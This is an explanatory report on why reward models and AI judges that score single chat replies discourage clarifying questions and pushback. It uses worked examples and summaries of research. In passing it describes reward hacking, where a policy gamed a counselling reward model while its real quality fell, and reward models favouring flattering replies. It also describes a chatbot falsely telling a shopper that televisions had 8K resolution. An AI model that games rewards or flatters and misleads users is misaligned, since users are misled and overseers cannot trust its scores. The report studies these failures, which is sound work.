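# Why judging AI replies one at a time discourages clarifying questions, and how to score replies by their later effects

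## How assistants are trained on scores for single replies

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models that only continue a text. Developers turn them into assistants through further training, much of which uses scores. A person or another model reads a conversation up to some point, along with a reply the assistant might send next, and scores that reply without seeing what happens afterwards. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more frequent.

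For many requests, scoring each reply on its own does little harm. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol has what they wanted as soon as the reply arrives, and a judge can check it immediately. Other replies become useful later in the conversation. If a user asks about "football", which means one sport in the United States and another in most other countries, the best response may be a *clarifying question*, a reply that asks for information needed to settle what the user wants. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows that GPT-4 and Gemini, at the time, both assumed one meaning for such a request and answered.

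A user who asks which antibiotic will clear up a cold needs *pushback*, meaning a reply that disagrees with the user, corrects a premise or advises against a request, because antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. A student who wants help the night before an algebra exam may gain most from an assistant that plans across turns. It could set one problem, see where the student goes wrong, and only then explain. In both cases, the first reply can look like less than the user asked for when judged alone, so scoring it that way is risky.

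### From preferences to a reward model

In training, a conversation is a list of alternating turns, starting with the user's first message u₁, the assistant's first reply a₁ and the user's second message u₂. At turn t, the assistant has to produce aₜ given the history hₜ = (u₁, a₁, …, uₜ), which is everything up to and including the user's latest message. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up and adds that the user has a goal which the assistant never observes directly. The assistant can only infer the goal from the messages, and people seldom put everything they want into the first one.

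The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation history and the action is a whole reply. Because the policy gives a distribution, developers can draw several replies to the same history and compare them.

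In standard practice, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, annotators produce the comparisons used in training by reading a conversation history and ranking options for the next assistant turn. They often mark a point on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a winner and a loser. The winning reply only has to be preferred to the alternative shown, so it may still be incorrect.

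In long conversations, annotators usually judge only the reply to the final message. Sometimes they judge the replies at every turn, and Lambert notes that the conversation then traditionally continues from the one they chose. They still choose before seeing how the conversation would go after either candidate, and no one learns how it would have gone after the rejected one.

People are too slow and too expensive to score every reply a model writes during training. In one fairly small experiment, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling assistant for 200 steps with 512 replies per step, or about 100,000 replies in total (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). Lambert estimates that a single preference judgment costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a leading AI model.

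So developers train a *reward model* to predict the annotators' choices. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, r(h, a), for a reply a to a history h. The standard way to connect these numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(h, A) − r(h, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The model is trained on conversation histories and pairs of replies, so it learns to predict the choice of an annotator who doesn't know how the conversation will continue.

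A policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's quirks. When Baldo and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, its scores kept climbing while results on an outside counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This failure, called reward hacking, is separate from the problem that the judge doesn't see a reply's later effects. Even a reward model that perfectly reproduced its annotators' preferences would reflect only what the annotators knew.

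### What an AI judge receives and returns

Instead of a model that outputs only a number, developers can use an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare another model's outputs. Training on human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a model supplies the preferences, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

The judging template in *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training such judges, is typical. It contains, in this order:

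1. an instruction to act as an impartial judge of two chatbots' responses;
2. the conversation history;
3. response A, then response B;
4. the required output, which is a short comparison on whichever criteria matter most for the question (correctness, helpfulness, safety, completeness and clarity are the examples), followed by a choice of A or B.

A judge model might compare response A, which names last year's football champions, with response B, which asks which sport the user means. The judge writes a few sentences about the two and ends with a letter giving its verdict, which software can turn into a preference label or a reward. The judge's prompt template doesn't include what the user would have said in reply to B.

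The judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. It also includes an instruction not to favour the longer response or the one that comes first, and it allows a tie. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training report for an NVIDIA model, the judge analyses the strengths and weaknesses of two replies, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one request, to check a reply against.

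The widely used Arena-Hard prompt, as *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces it, has the judge write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, and choose among five verdicts from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". It also includes the guidance that, when a request is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more helpful than answering on assumptions. So a developer can instruct a judge to value questions, but the judge still has to guess whether a given user would have found the request ambiguous and whether the assistant's question would have cleared it up.

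In this report, a *reply-level judge* is any person, reward model or AI judge that scores one assistant reply based on the conversation so far, without seeing what follows.

### From scores to a changed model

Three algorithms account for much of the work of turning judgements into a different policy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the policy write replies, then raises the probability of replies that score higher than a second network predicted. It limits the size of each update so that one batch of replies cannot change the policy much.

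Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on stored pairs of replies, making the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, as measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no newly generated replies.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy write several replies to the same conversation history, then subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. Many versions also divide the result by the spread of the group's scores. If four replies score 2, 4, 5 and 5, the average is 4, so training makes the first reply less probable, leaves the second unchanged and makes the last two more probable.

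PPO and GRPO train the policy to raise whatever score they are given, and DPO trains it to favor whichever reply is labeled as better, so any short-sightedness comes from the scores or labels. If a clarifying question scores 2 in a group where confident guesses score 5, the policy will learn to ask less, even if the question would have led to a perfect answer one turn later.

### One decision, or a sequence of them

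How developers split the data determines the horizon. In the common procedure, which Suh and colleagues describe, a recorded conversation with n user messages becomes n separate training examples. In the t-th example, the policy receives the history hₜ and writes one reply, a judge scores that reply, and the example ends. In reinforcement learning this is a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward, and the choice does not affect the next situation. Lambert likewise notes, in comparing RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, that the prompts come from a dataset and the model's reply does not determine the next prompt.

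Suppose that in a recorded conversation, a user asked for a weekend itinerary, an older model produced one for Paris, and the user objected that they had small children. During training, the policy might respond to the first message by asking who is travelling. The judge scores that question, and the example ends. The second training example from this conversation still contains the older model's Paris itinerary and the user's objection to it, so nobody answers the policy's question.

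An advantage of the method is that the histories contain real people's words. In one benchmark comparison by Suh and colleagues, it beat training against language models that role-played users.

The alternative is to treat the conversation as a sequence in which each reply affects what the user says next. The next history, hₜ₊₁, then consists of hₜ, the policy's reply aₜ, and a new user message uₜ₊₁ that depends on both. The user becomes part of the policy's environment. This view distinguishes three quantities that the bandit view treats as one.

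The *immediate reward* is the score of one reply given the history before it:

rₜ = r(hₜ, aₜ)

The *conversation-level reward* is one score for a whole conversation τ = (u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ). A simple version is

R(τ) = 1 if the user's goal was met at the end, and 0 otherwise

The *action value* of a reply is the total reward to expect if the assistant sends it now and the conversation then runs its course. When the only reward is the one at the end, this is

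Q(hₜ, aₜ) = E[R(τ) | hₜ, aₜ]

The E stands for an average over what the user might say next and how the policy might reply in turn. Since the average depends on the policy's later replies, a clarifying question has a high action value only if the model makes good use of the answer, so the same question can be worth asking for one model but not for another.

In a bandit, the conversation ends after one reply, so the immediate reward is the only reward. Training on it does no harm as long as it ranks replies in the same order as the action value would, as it surely does when a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol. An annotator could also score a clarifying question by its likely consequences. But the annotator would have to predict the user's answer and the model's next reply from the question alone, and reply-level data can't be used to check those predictions.

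### Where reply-level scoring is still in use

This way of training is less dominant than it was when ChatGPT appeared. Baldo and colleagues describe a shift towards verifiable rewards, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code, which are now standard where a program can do the checking. Preference models are still used for open-ended work that a program can't check. This includes a good deal of ordinary conversation, where questions and pushback matter most.

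Recent technical reports describe several versions of this training. Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in November 2026, used the least of each conversation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its helpfulness training kept only the first user message, and a judge model calibrated to human labels compared the policy's reply with a fixed reference response. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* follows one the company used in 2025, in which the policy writes several replies to a prompt and a judge compares every pair.

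In two reports on spoken assistants, "multi-turn" means that the judge is given the earlier dialogue when it scores a reply. In the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the reward model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply, given the same dialogue history. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) combines a similar comparison with a PPO-style objective, and says it includes multi-turn data for consistency across exchanges. Such a judge can detect that a reply contradicts something said earlier, but it cannot detect that the reply will cause a misunderstanding later in the conversation.

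The counselling assistant of Baldo and colleagues is perhaps the clearest example, because counselling depends heavily on what a patient says next. In the main experiment, the policy wrote the next reply to a conversation from a private set of 10,000 samples, and a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. Baldo and colleagues also tried a version in which the policy talked with a simulated patient for several turns, but the reward was still an average of scores for individual replies, with no score for how the conversation turned out.

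Evaluations often score single replies too. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of what data to buy with a fixed training budget, uses a judge prompt containing a message history that ends with a user question and two possible responses to rank. A developer who trains for later effects but measures progress with such a prompt may see little of the benefit.

It is harder to say how much the best-known assistants depend on reply-level scores because, as Lambert points out, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released the full details of how they train their models. Suh and colleagues call single-turn training widely adopted, and the published training recipes support that claim.

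## Why a score for one reply favours answering over asking

Suppose a user asks who won the football championship last year, and 60% of the people who send this message mean soccer while 40% mean American football. An assistant that immediately names the soccer champion is right with probability 0.6. An assistant that first asks which sport the user means reaches the right answer with probability 0.95, short of 1 because a few users reply vaguely or leave. If we subtract, say, 0.1 for the time and patience the extra exchange takes, the question has an action value of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

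Suppose a reply-level judge gives 0.6 to an answer that names a champion and 0.3 to a clarifying question that names nobody. These numbers are invented, but Zhang and colleagues speculate that real preference data has a gap in the same direction, because annotators may favour "complete but presumptuous answers" over a question that leaves the request open.

A judge could give 0.3 to a reply worth 0.85 because of any of three failures, which do the same damage in training but need different fixes. The score may leave out reward that arrives later (*horizon*). The judge may try to predict the later reward and get it wrong (*foresight*). Or the judge, or most of a panel of raters, may settle on one reading of the request, so that a presumptuous answer based on that reading looks correct (*aggregation*).

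### What the low score does in training

Suppose the policy asks in one reply out of eight, and GRPO draws a group with seven answers and one question. The judge's scores average 0.56 and the true values average 0.63, which gives these relative scores:

| Reply | Judge's score | Relative to group mean | Value by final outcome | Relative to group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven answers | 0.60 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
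| The question | 0.30 | −0.26 | 0.85 | +0.22 |

Each update changes little, but the changes compound. In a simplified version of the training, each round multiplies a reply's probability by *e* raised to its relative score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The share of replies that are questions starts at 12.5%. When the judge scores the replies, that share falls to 0.7% after ten rounds and 0.04% after twenty. When the final outcome determines the scores, it rises to 64% after ten rounds and 95% after twenty.

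The decline is also hard to reverse. Once the policy asks 0.7% of the time, only about one in 18 groups of eight replies contains a question, and after twenty rounds only about one in 350 does. In a group without a question, the algorithm can't compare answering with asking. A developer who corrects the score at that point may find almost no questions left to reward.

A model that favours answering over asking can still notice ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones when told to classify the questions, but when told to answer them, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

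The contrast is probably somewhat weaker than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous and the newest was GPT-4.1. Su and Cardie blame reward signals, which fits the arithmetic above, but they compared finished models without varying the training.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading, *q* the probability of success after asking, and *c* the cost of the exchange. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering at once is worth *p* and asking is worth *q* − *c*. So the assistant should ask when

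*q* − *c* > *p*

In the football example, the break-even point is 0.85. If the user had also mentioned a quarterback, the American reading might have a probability of 0.97. Answering would then be worth 0.97 and asking would still be worth 0.85, so a judge would be right to mark the question down. Training that simply rewarded questions would make the assistant worse on requests like this one.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version of the rule. To score each candidate question, the agent works out how well it could act after each possible answer, averages over those answers, and subtracts the value of acting now and a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the highest-scoring question only if its score is positive.

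This version also covers harmful mistakes. If a wrong answer scores −*L* instead of 0, the rule becomes (*q* − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *c*. Suppose a request's most likely reading has a probability of 0.9. With *L* = 0, asking gains 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant should answer. If the request concerns a drug dose and *L* = 2, asking gains 0.15, so the assistant should ask.

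*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow much the same logic, and ask a clarifying question when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information. In the football example, that expected loss is 0.4.

A question is also worth asking only if it can change what the assistant does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if its answer would change neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it may do, nor the value of its later actions. Asking how long the user has followed football may sound attentive, but it doesn't help to identify the champion. A judge that scores single replies could also err by rewarding questions for sounding attentive.

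The penalty term is mostly a design choice. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalises length. A message within its word budget has no penalty, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the budget. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. A question on one task uses up help that another might need, though the agent can keep working while it waits.

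*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored whole conversations in a similar way, as success minus penalties for the assistant's words and for useless questions. On ambiguous factual questions, K2-Think V2 found the user's meaning 74% of the time, but it took about four rounds of questions and scored −4.2. K2-V2 almost never asked and found the meaning only 39% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.66, with 84% success and 1.4 rounds on average.

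The benchmark makes asking look more valuable than it would be in ordinary use. Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant reading, then chose the user's meaning at random, giving each candidate reading equal odds. In real requests, the odds between two readings are often 60/40 or 97/3.

### Three ways to arrive at 0.3

Suppose the judge rates only what the reply itself delivers, and does so perfectly. The answer delivers 0.6 on average, while the question delivers nothing yet and lowers the score by 0.1. Reinforcement learning usually weights later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With a later reward of 0.95, the question is worth −0.1 + 0.95γ, which beats the answer only if γ is above about 0.74. In the bandit set-up, the example ends after one reply, which is equivalent to γ = 0. Hiring better raters would not help, because their ratings would still leave out the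 later reward.

A judge that tries to count what comes later will rank the question first only if it estimates that asking would succeed more than 70% of the time. A score of 0.3 implies an estimate of 40%, and nothing in reply-level data would correct it.

The reply can also distort the rater's prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding people's immediate assessments teaches a model to produce unrealistic optimism, because a rater's expectations depend partly on what the model just told them. A confident answer about soccer could persuade a rater that the user must have meant soccer.

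Combining ratings can produce the wrong label even when every rater has perfect foresight, if each has only one reading in mind. For a rater who means soccer, the answer is worth 1 and the question 0.85, because the question only delays a correct answer. For a rater who means the American game, the answer is worth 0 and the question is still worth 0.85. The 60% of raters who mean soccer therefore prefer the answer, and they are right about their own case.

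Averaged over everyone, though, the question is worth 0.85 and the answer 0.6. Compared with the answer, the question is worth 0.15 less to each soccer fan and 0.85 more to each fan of the American game. A vote records which reply each rater prefers but not by how much. A majority of five raters would choose the answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, so adding raters makes the label worse.

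Keeping the individual votes does not solve this either. The Bradley-Terry model fits a 60/40 split by putting the answer 0.41 points ahead.

People often interpret the same question differently. Natural Questions is a collection of real Google searches with up to five annotators per question. Zhang and colleagues report that 42% of questions in its development set received several distinct answers, although some differed only in format. A later annotation effort, AmbigQA, marked about 56% of the questions as ambiguous. With one annotator per request, most of this disagreement would not show up.

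An AI judge may be in the same position as a single annotator. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer first, which could even commit it to one interpretation of the user's request.

The training algorithm can lose the same information. Suppose a developer scores each group of eight replies by the final outcome for one simulated user, who means one particular sport. In 60% of groups, the seven answers score 1 and the question, which averages 0.85, is 0.13 below the group mean. In the other 40%, the answers score 0 and the question is 0.74 above the mean. Across all groups, the question averages 0.22 above the mean, as before.

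But many versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When seven of eight scores are identical, the eighth is always about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, however large the gap. The question then gets −2.6 in 60% of groups and +2.6 in 40%, an average of about −0.5. Training would suppress a useful question even though the reward measured the final outcome correctly. Averaging each reply's outcome over several users before comparing the replies avoids the problem.

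It is unclear how much each cause contributes in practice. Zhang and colleagues propose a label based on the answer that follows the question. This label lets annotators see the outcome and also counts success across different readings, so if it improves results, we can't tell which change mattered more.

### Disagreement and planning

Pushback has the same problem, and its benefit often takes longer to appear. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three models on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome said that none fitted. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, so the disappointing reply is better by one point. But the shopper can't see the product data and may well rate the false claim higher.

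A clarifying question usually helps within a turn or two. The benefit of pushback may appear only after the conversation has ended, when the television arrives or the antibiotics fail to cure the cold, so asking users how satisfied they are with the whole conversation would still miss it. And if most raters share the user's misconception, they can mistake a correct reply for an error, which is the aggregation problem again.

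Reward models can learn from people to favour agreeable replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models and found that their preference for such replies was about as strong as that of human raters. Making such a model match its annotators more closely would leave this bias in place.

As with questions, more pushback isn't always better. If raising a doubt carries a penalty of 0.1 and prevents a loss of 1 whenever the user is mistaken, it helps on average only when the chance of a mistake is above 10%.

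Scoring replies one at a time also fails to reward planning across turns. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants an engaging article. A model trained on single-turn rewards might draft a good introduction and later a good conclusion, and score well for both, even though the two don't flow together.

A judge that sees the conversation history can catch some of this, but not all of it. Suppose an article's score is the average of its two sections' scores, minus 0.4 if their tones clash. A playful introduction scores 0.9 and a sober one 0.8. A sober conclusion suits the material much better than a playful one, so it scores 0.9 and the playful one 0.5. Choosing each section in isolation gives a playful introduction and a sober conclusion, which clash, so the article scores 0.5. A judge that sees the introduction will choose a playful conclusion to avoid the clash,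 which raises the score to 0.7. Two sober sections would have scored 0.85, but by the time the judge sees the conclusion, the policy has already chosen the playful introduction because it scored higher.

### Can raters already judge a reply by its expected future?

A good objection to much of this is that people can consider what a reply will lead to when they score it. A chess player shown two positions will prefer the one that leads to a win, even if no piece has been captured yet. If annotators judge chat replies in the same way, their scores for single replies already include the replies' expected later effects.

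Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this idea outside chat. Researchers in preference learning usually assume that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the stretch of behaviour they are shown. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare *regret*, how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions.

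In one illustration, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because only the second has been damaged so far, whereas regret favours the second. A confident guess about an ambiguous request resembles the speeding car, and a clarifying question resembles the scrape.

Their participants learned to steer a delivery van across a grid, with known payoffs for reaching the destination, picking up coins and hitting obstacles. They then compared pairs of short routes. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the regret model had a prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for assigning even odds to every pair (lower is better). The regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57%, and partial return roughly 54%. So people did take into account where a route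 was leading, but the regret model predicted their choices only modestly better than partial return, the usual assumption.

The follow-up applies the idea to chat assistants. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that the training of ChatGPT and similar systems treats a multi-turn task as a bandit, with γ = 0, and call this "an unexplained decision". Then they show when it does no harm. The *optimal advantage* of a reply is

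A\*(h, a) = Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h)

Q\* is the action value if the assistant makes the best possible choices after this reply, and V\* is the value of the best reply available now. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. In the football example, V\* is 0.85, so the question has an advantage of 0 and the answer has an advantage of −0.25.

If people's preferences reflect regret, a model fitted to those preferences learns advantages, even if its developers call them rewards. The best reply in any situation has an advantage of 0, so an assistant that always chooses the best reply gets no further reward from later turns, and the discount factor has no effect. Picking the highest-scoring reply at each turn is then the best policy for the whole conversation. In the group of eight, the clarifying question scores +0.22, the same as when replies were scored by the final outcome.

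The objection is therefore right that, in principle, scores for single replies can teach a model to ask. But chat annotators may not supply such scores, because they know neither the user's goal nor the user's next message, whereas participants in the grid experiment knew all the payoffs and how the van would move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true where they have less expertise.

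Regret also assumes that the assistant will respond well afterwards. If a weak model answered correctly after only 65% of users' clarifications, its question would be worth 0.55, less than a guess. An annotator who imagined a competent follow-up would still prefer the question, and training would teach the model to ask for information it can't reliably use.

A person's mistaken beliefs can also mislead a system that learns from their choices. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person watching a robot look for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will come back on the right, so they prefer it to go left. A learning system that interprets this choice as based on regret, and assumes that the person understands the grid, will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

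Marklund and Van Roy instead model the choice as depending on the reward so far plus the person's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Under their assumptions, this model separates what people want from what they believe. An annotator who marks down questions because "users never answer them" makes the same kind of mistake as the person watching the robot. But comparing single replies to the same message reveals only the sum of the two parts, so it can't show whether the annotator dislikes questions or just expects them to fail.

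In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried several ways developers might get annotators to think ahead, again with grid tasks. Showing people the calculated regret of each route moved their choices towards those based on regret. Teaching them to calculate regret themselves did too, but the training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

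Changing only the question had a small effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted people's choices significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not shift them significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine people, and their untrained choices were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that one extra line in the annotation guidelines would be enough.

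The bias against asking, then, depends on what the judge knows about later events and whether the score counts them, not on judging one reply at a time. If the judge knew that the football question was worth 0.85 and scored it accordingly, ordinary reply-level training would make the model ask more often. Scoring a whole conversation isn't automatically better. A judge that assumes the user meant soccer can read the exchange to its end and still call the question a waste of time, and a judge that looks no further than the user's satisfaction will still reward selling the wrong television.

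## Evidence that preference training suppresses questions and disagreement

The scores in the football example were invented. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared what people and real models wrote at the same points in the same conversations.

They counted three kinds of message that help two speakers understand each other. A clarifying question checks what the speaker meant, as when a student describes being the leader of a class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question assumes the meaning is clear and asks for more. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only shows that the listener has understood.

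The researchers took 100 conversations between people from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. For every message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they had GPT-3.5 write its own version from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own well. The table gives the share of messages of each kind.

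| Setting | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Fundraising | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers did. It asked almost no clarifying questions in any setting, though people asked few as well.

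GPT-3.5 also asked questions at different moments than the original speakers did. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and 0.002 for clarifying questions. Two people judging the same emotional-support conversations reached 0.36 and 0.48.

### What training did to the questions

To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and saved ten versions during each. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Then they ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of replies that an AI judge had rated.

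The model's agreement with people about when to ask showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but declined during DPO. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and agreement was −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.78 for clarifying questions. The researchers had started DPO from the supervised version that agreed best with people, so some decline was likely by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a steady decline across ten versions.

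This is fairly direct evidence that preference training on ordinary data makes a model worse at asking questions, though it concerns when the model asks more than how often. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-ups fell from 20% of messages after supervised fine-tuning to 16% after DPO, compared with 28% for people. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a change well within the margin of error, compared with 3% for people. Most of the gap between the model and people therefore existed before preference training.

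A second comparison used Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. PPO lowered the rate of the three kinds of message by 7% on average, and DPO lowered it by 12%. Agreement with people about when to use them fell much further, by 39% with PPO and 42.5% with DPO.

Preferred replies in the UltraFeedback dataset are also less likely than rejected ones to contain a question (13.8% versus 18.4%). However, this counts every question, including "Would you like to know more?", and most of the requests were presumably clear. The rejected replies may also have lost for unrelated reasons.

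A direct test would be to write a good question and a good answer for each of a set of ambiguous requests, then see which one a reward model or AI judge prefers. Few such tests have been published. The UltraFeedback count is probably the closest evidence available, but it doesn't measure how much a typical judge lowers the score of a useful question.

### Questions in real chat logs

People who role-play a counselling session may behave differently from people who want something from a chatbot. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, therefore studied logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They found that assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as assistants.

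The study compares these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Those human assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, the same raw rate as the chatbots.

Users had more trouble with the chatbots. In the chatbot logs, about 23% of user messages corrected a misunderstanding or reworded an earlier request, compared with about 7% in MultiWOZ. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. MultiWOZ has simpler tasks, so part of the contrast may come from the requests. But if the chatbot users did make vaguer requests, 2% looks too low.

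Early trouble in a conversation predicts later trouble. In WildChat, users corrected the assistant, reworded their request or started over at the first opportunity in 12% of conversations. After one such turn, the chance of another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. This fits the idea that a wrong guess takes several turns to fix, though a hard or badly worded request could also cause both the early and the later trouble.

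Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to forecast from the opening message alone whether the user would later run into difficulty, and kept the messages it forecast confidently and correctly. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the right kind of initiative on 2% of the messages that called for a clarifying or follow-up question, and behaved correctly on 96% of those that called for neither.

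Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though plenty of people would rather have a list of common causes. Still, the scores rose when the researchers used the forecaster. If it predicted trouble, they added an instruction to ask a question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% with this change, while the unaided models averaged 23%. The small model could already ask questions but didn't do so by default.

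### Answering before the facts are in

A model that doesn't ask clarifying questions has to fill gaps in a request with assumptions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these assumptions using 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. An arithmetic problem might open with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mention that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

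Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when they got all the pieces in one message, so splitting the instruction did little harm in itself. Scores in the best runs fell only modestly. Consistency fell more, as the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others.

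Laban and colleagues partly blame early answers. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, scores averaged 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This difference may not show the effect of waiting, because the models chose when to answer. A correct answer also ended the conversation, so if "late" is measured relative to the conversation's actual length, a first attempt that succeeded would always count as late.

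In another, cleaner experiment, the simulated user restated every piece in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o scored 77, up from 59 without the restatement, but it scored 91 when it got the same pieces at the start, with no earlier conversation. Something in the earlier turns, probably the model's own premature answers, was still lowering its score.

The simulated user kept volunteering information whether or not the assistant asked. A model could have done well just by waiting, so the study measures haste more than a failure to ask. It also compares finished models, so the haste could come from any part of their training. All 15 models are at least a year and a half old. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result in the 2026 tests by Ta and colleagues suggests that newer models can do better.

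A model can fail to ask a clarifying question even when it has relevant background information. Su and Cardie found that models usually recognised ambiguous questions but seldom asked about them. When the test was repeated with relevant Wikipedia passages attached, the models were even less likely to ask, although a passage can't show which Annie film a user has in mind when they ask who played Annie. The average accuracy of their answers to ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%. Having material for an answer seems to have been enough to make the models give one.

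Other tests suggest that models ask at the wrong times, which is a different problem from asking too little. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested an ordinary instruction-following model on dialogues in which a phrase could refer to more than one thing. The model asked no question in 74% of the ambiguous cases, but asked one in 52% of the cases that needed none. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of a version that never asked.

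The prompt can also make a model ask too many questions instead of too few. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gave a model a list of actions that included asking for clarification, and the model asked too often on the same collection of ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie used. With the same approach, the model often answered directly when the questions were about tables and came with an earlier conversation. A low rate of clarifying questions under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what training did to the model.

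### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

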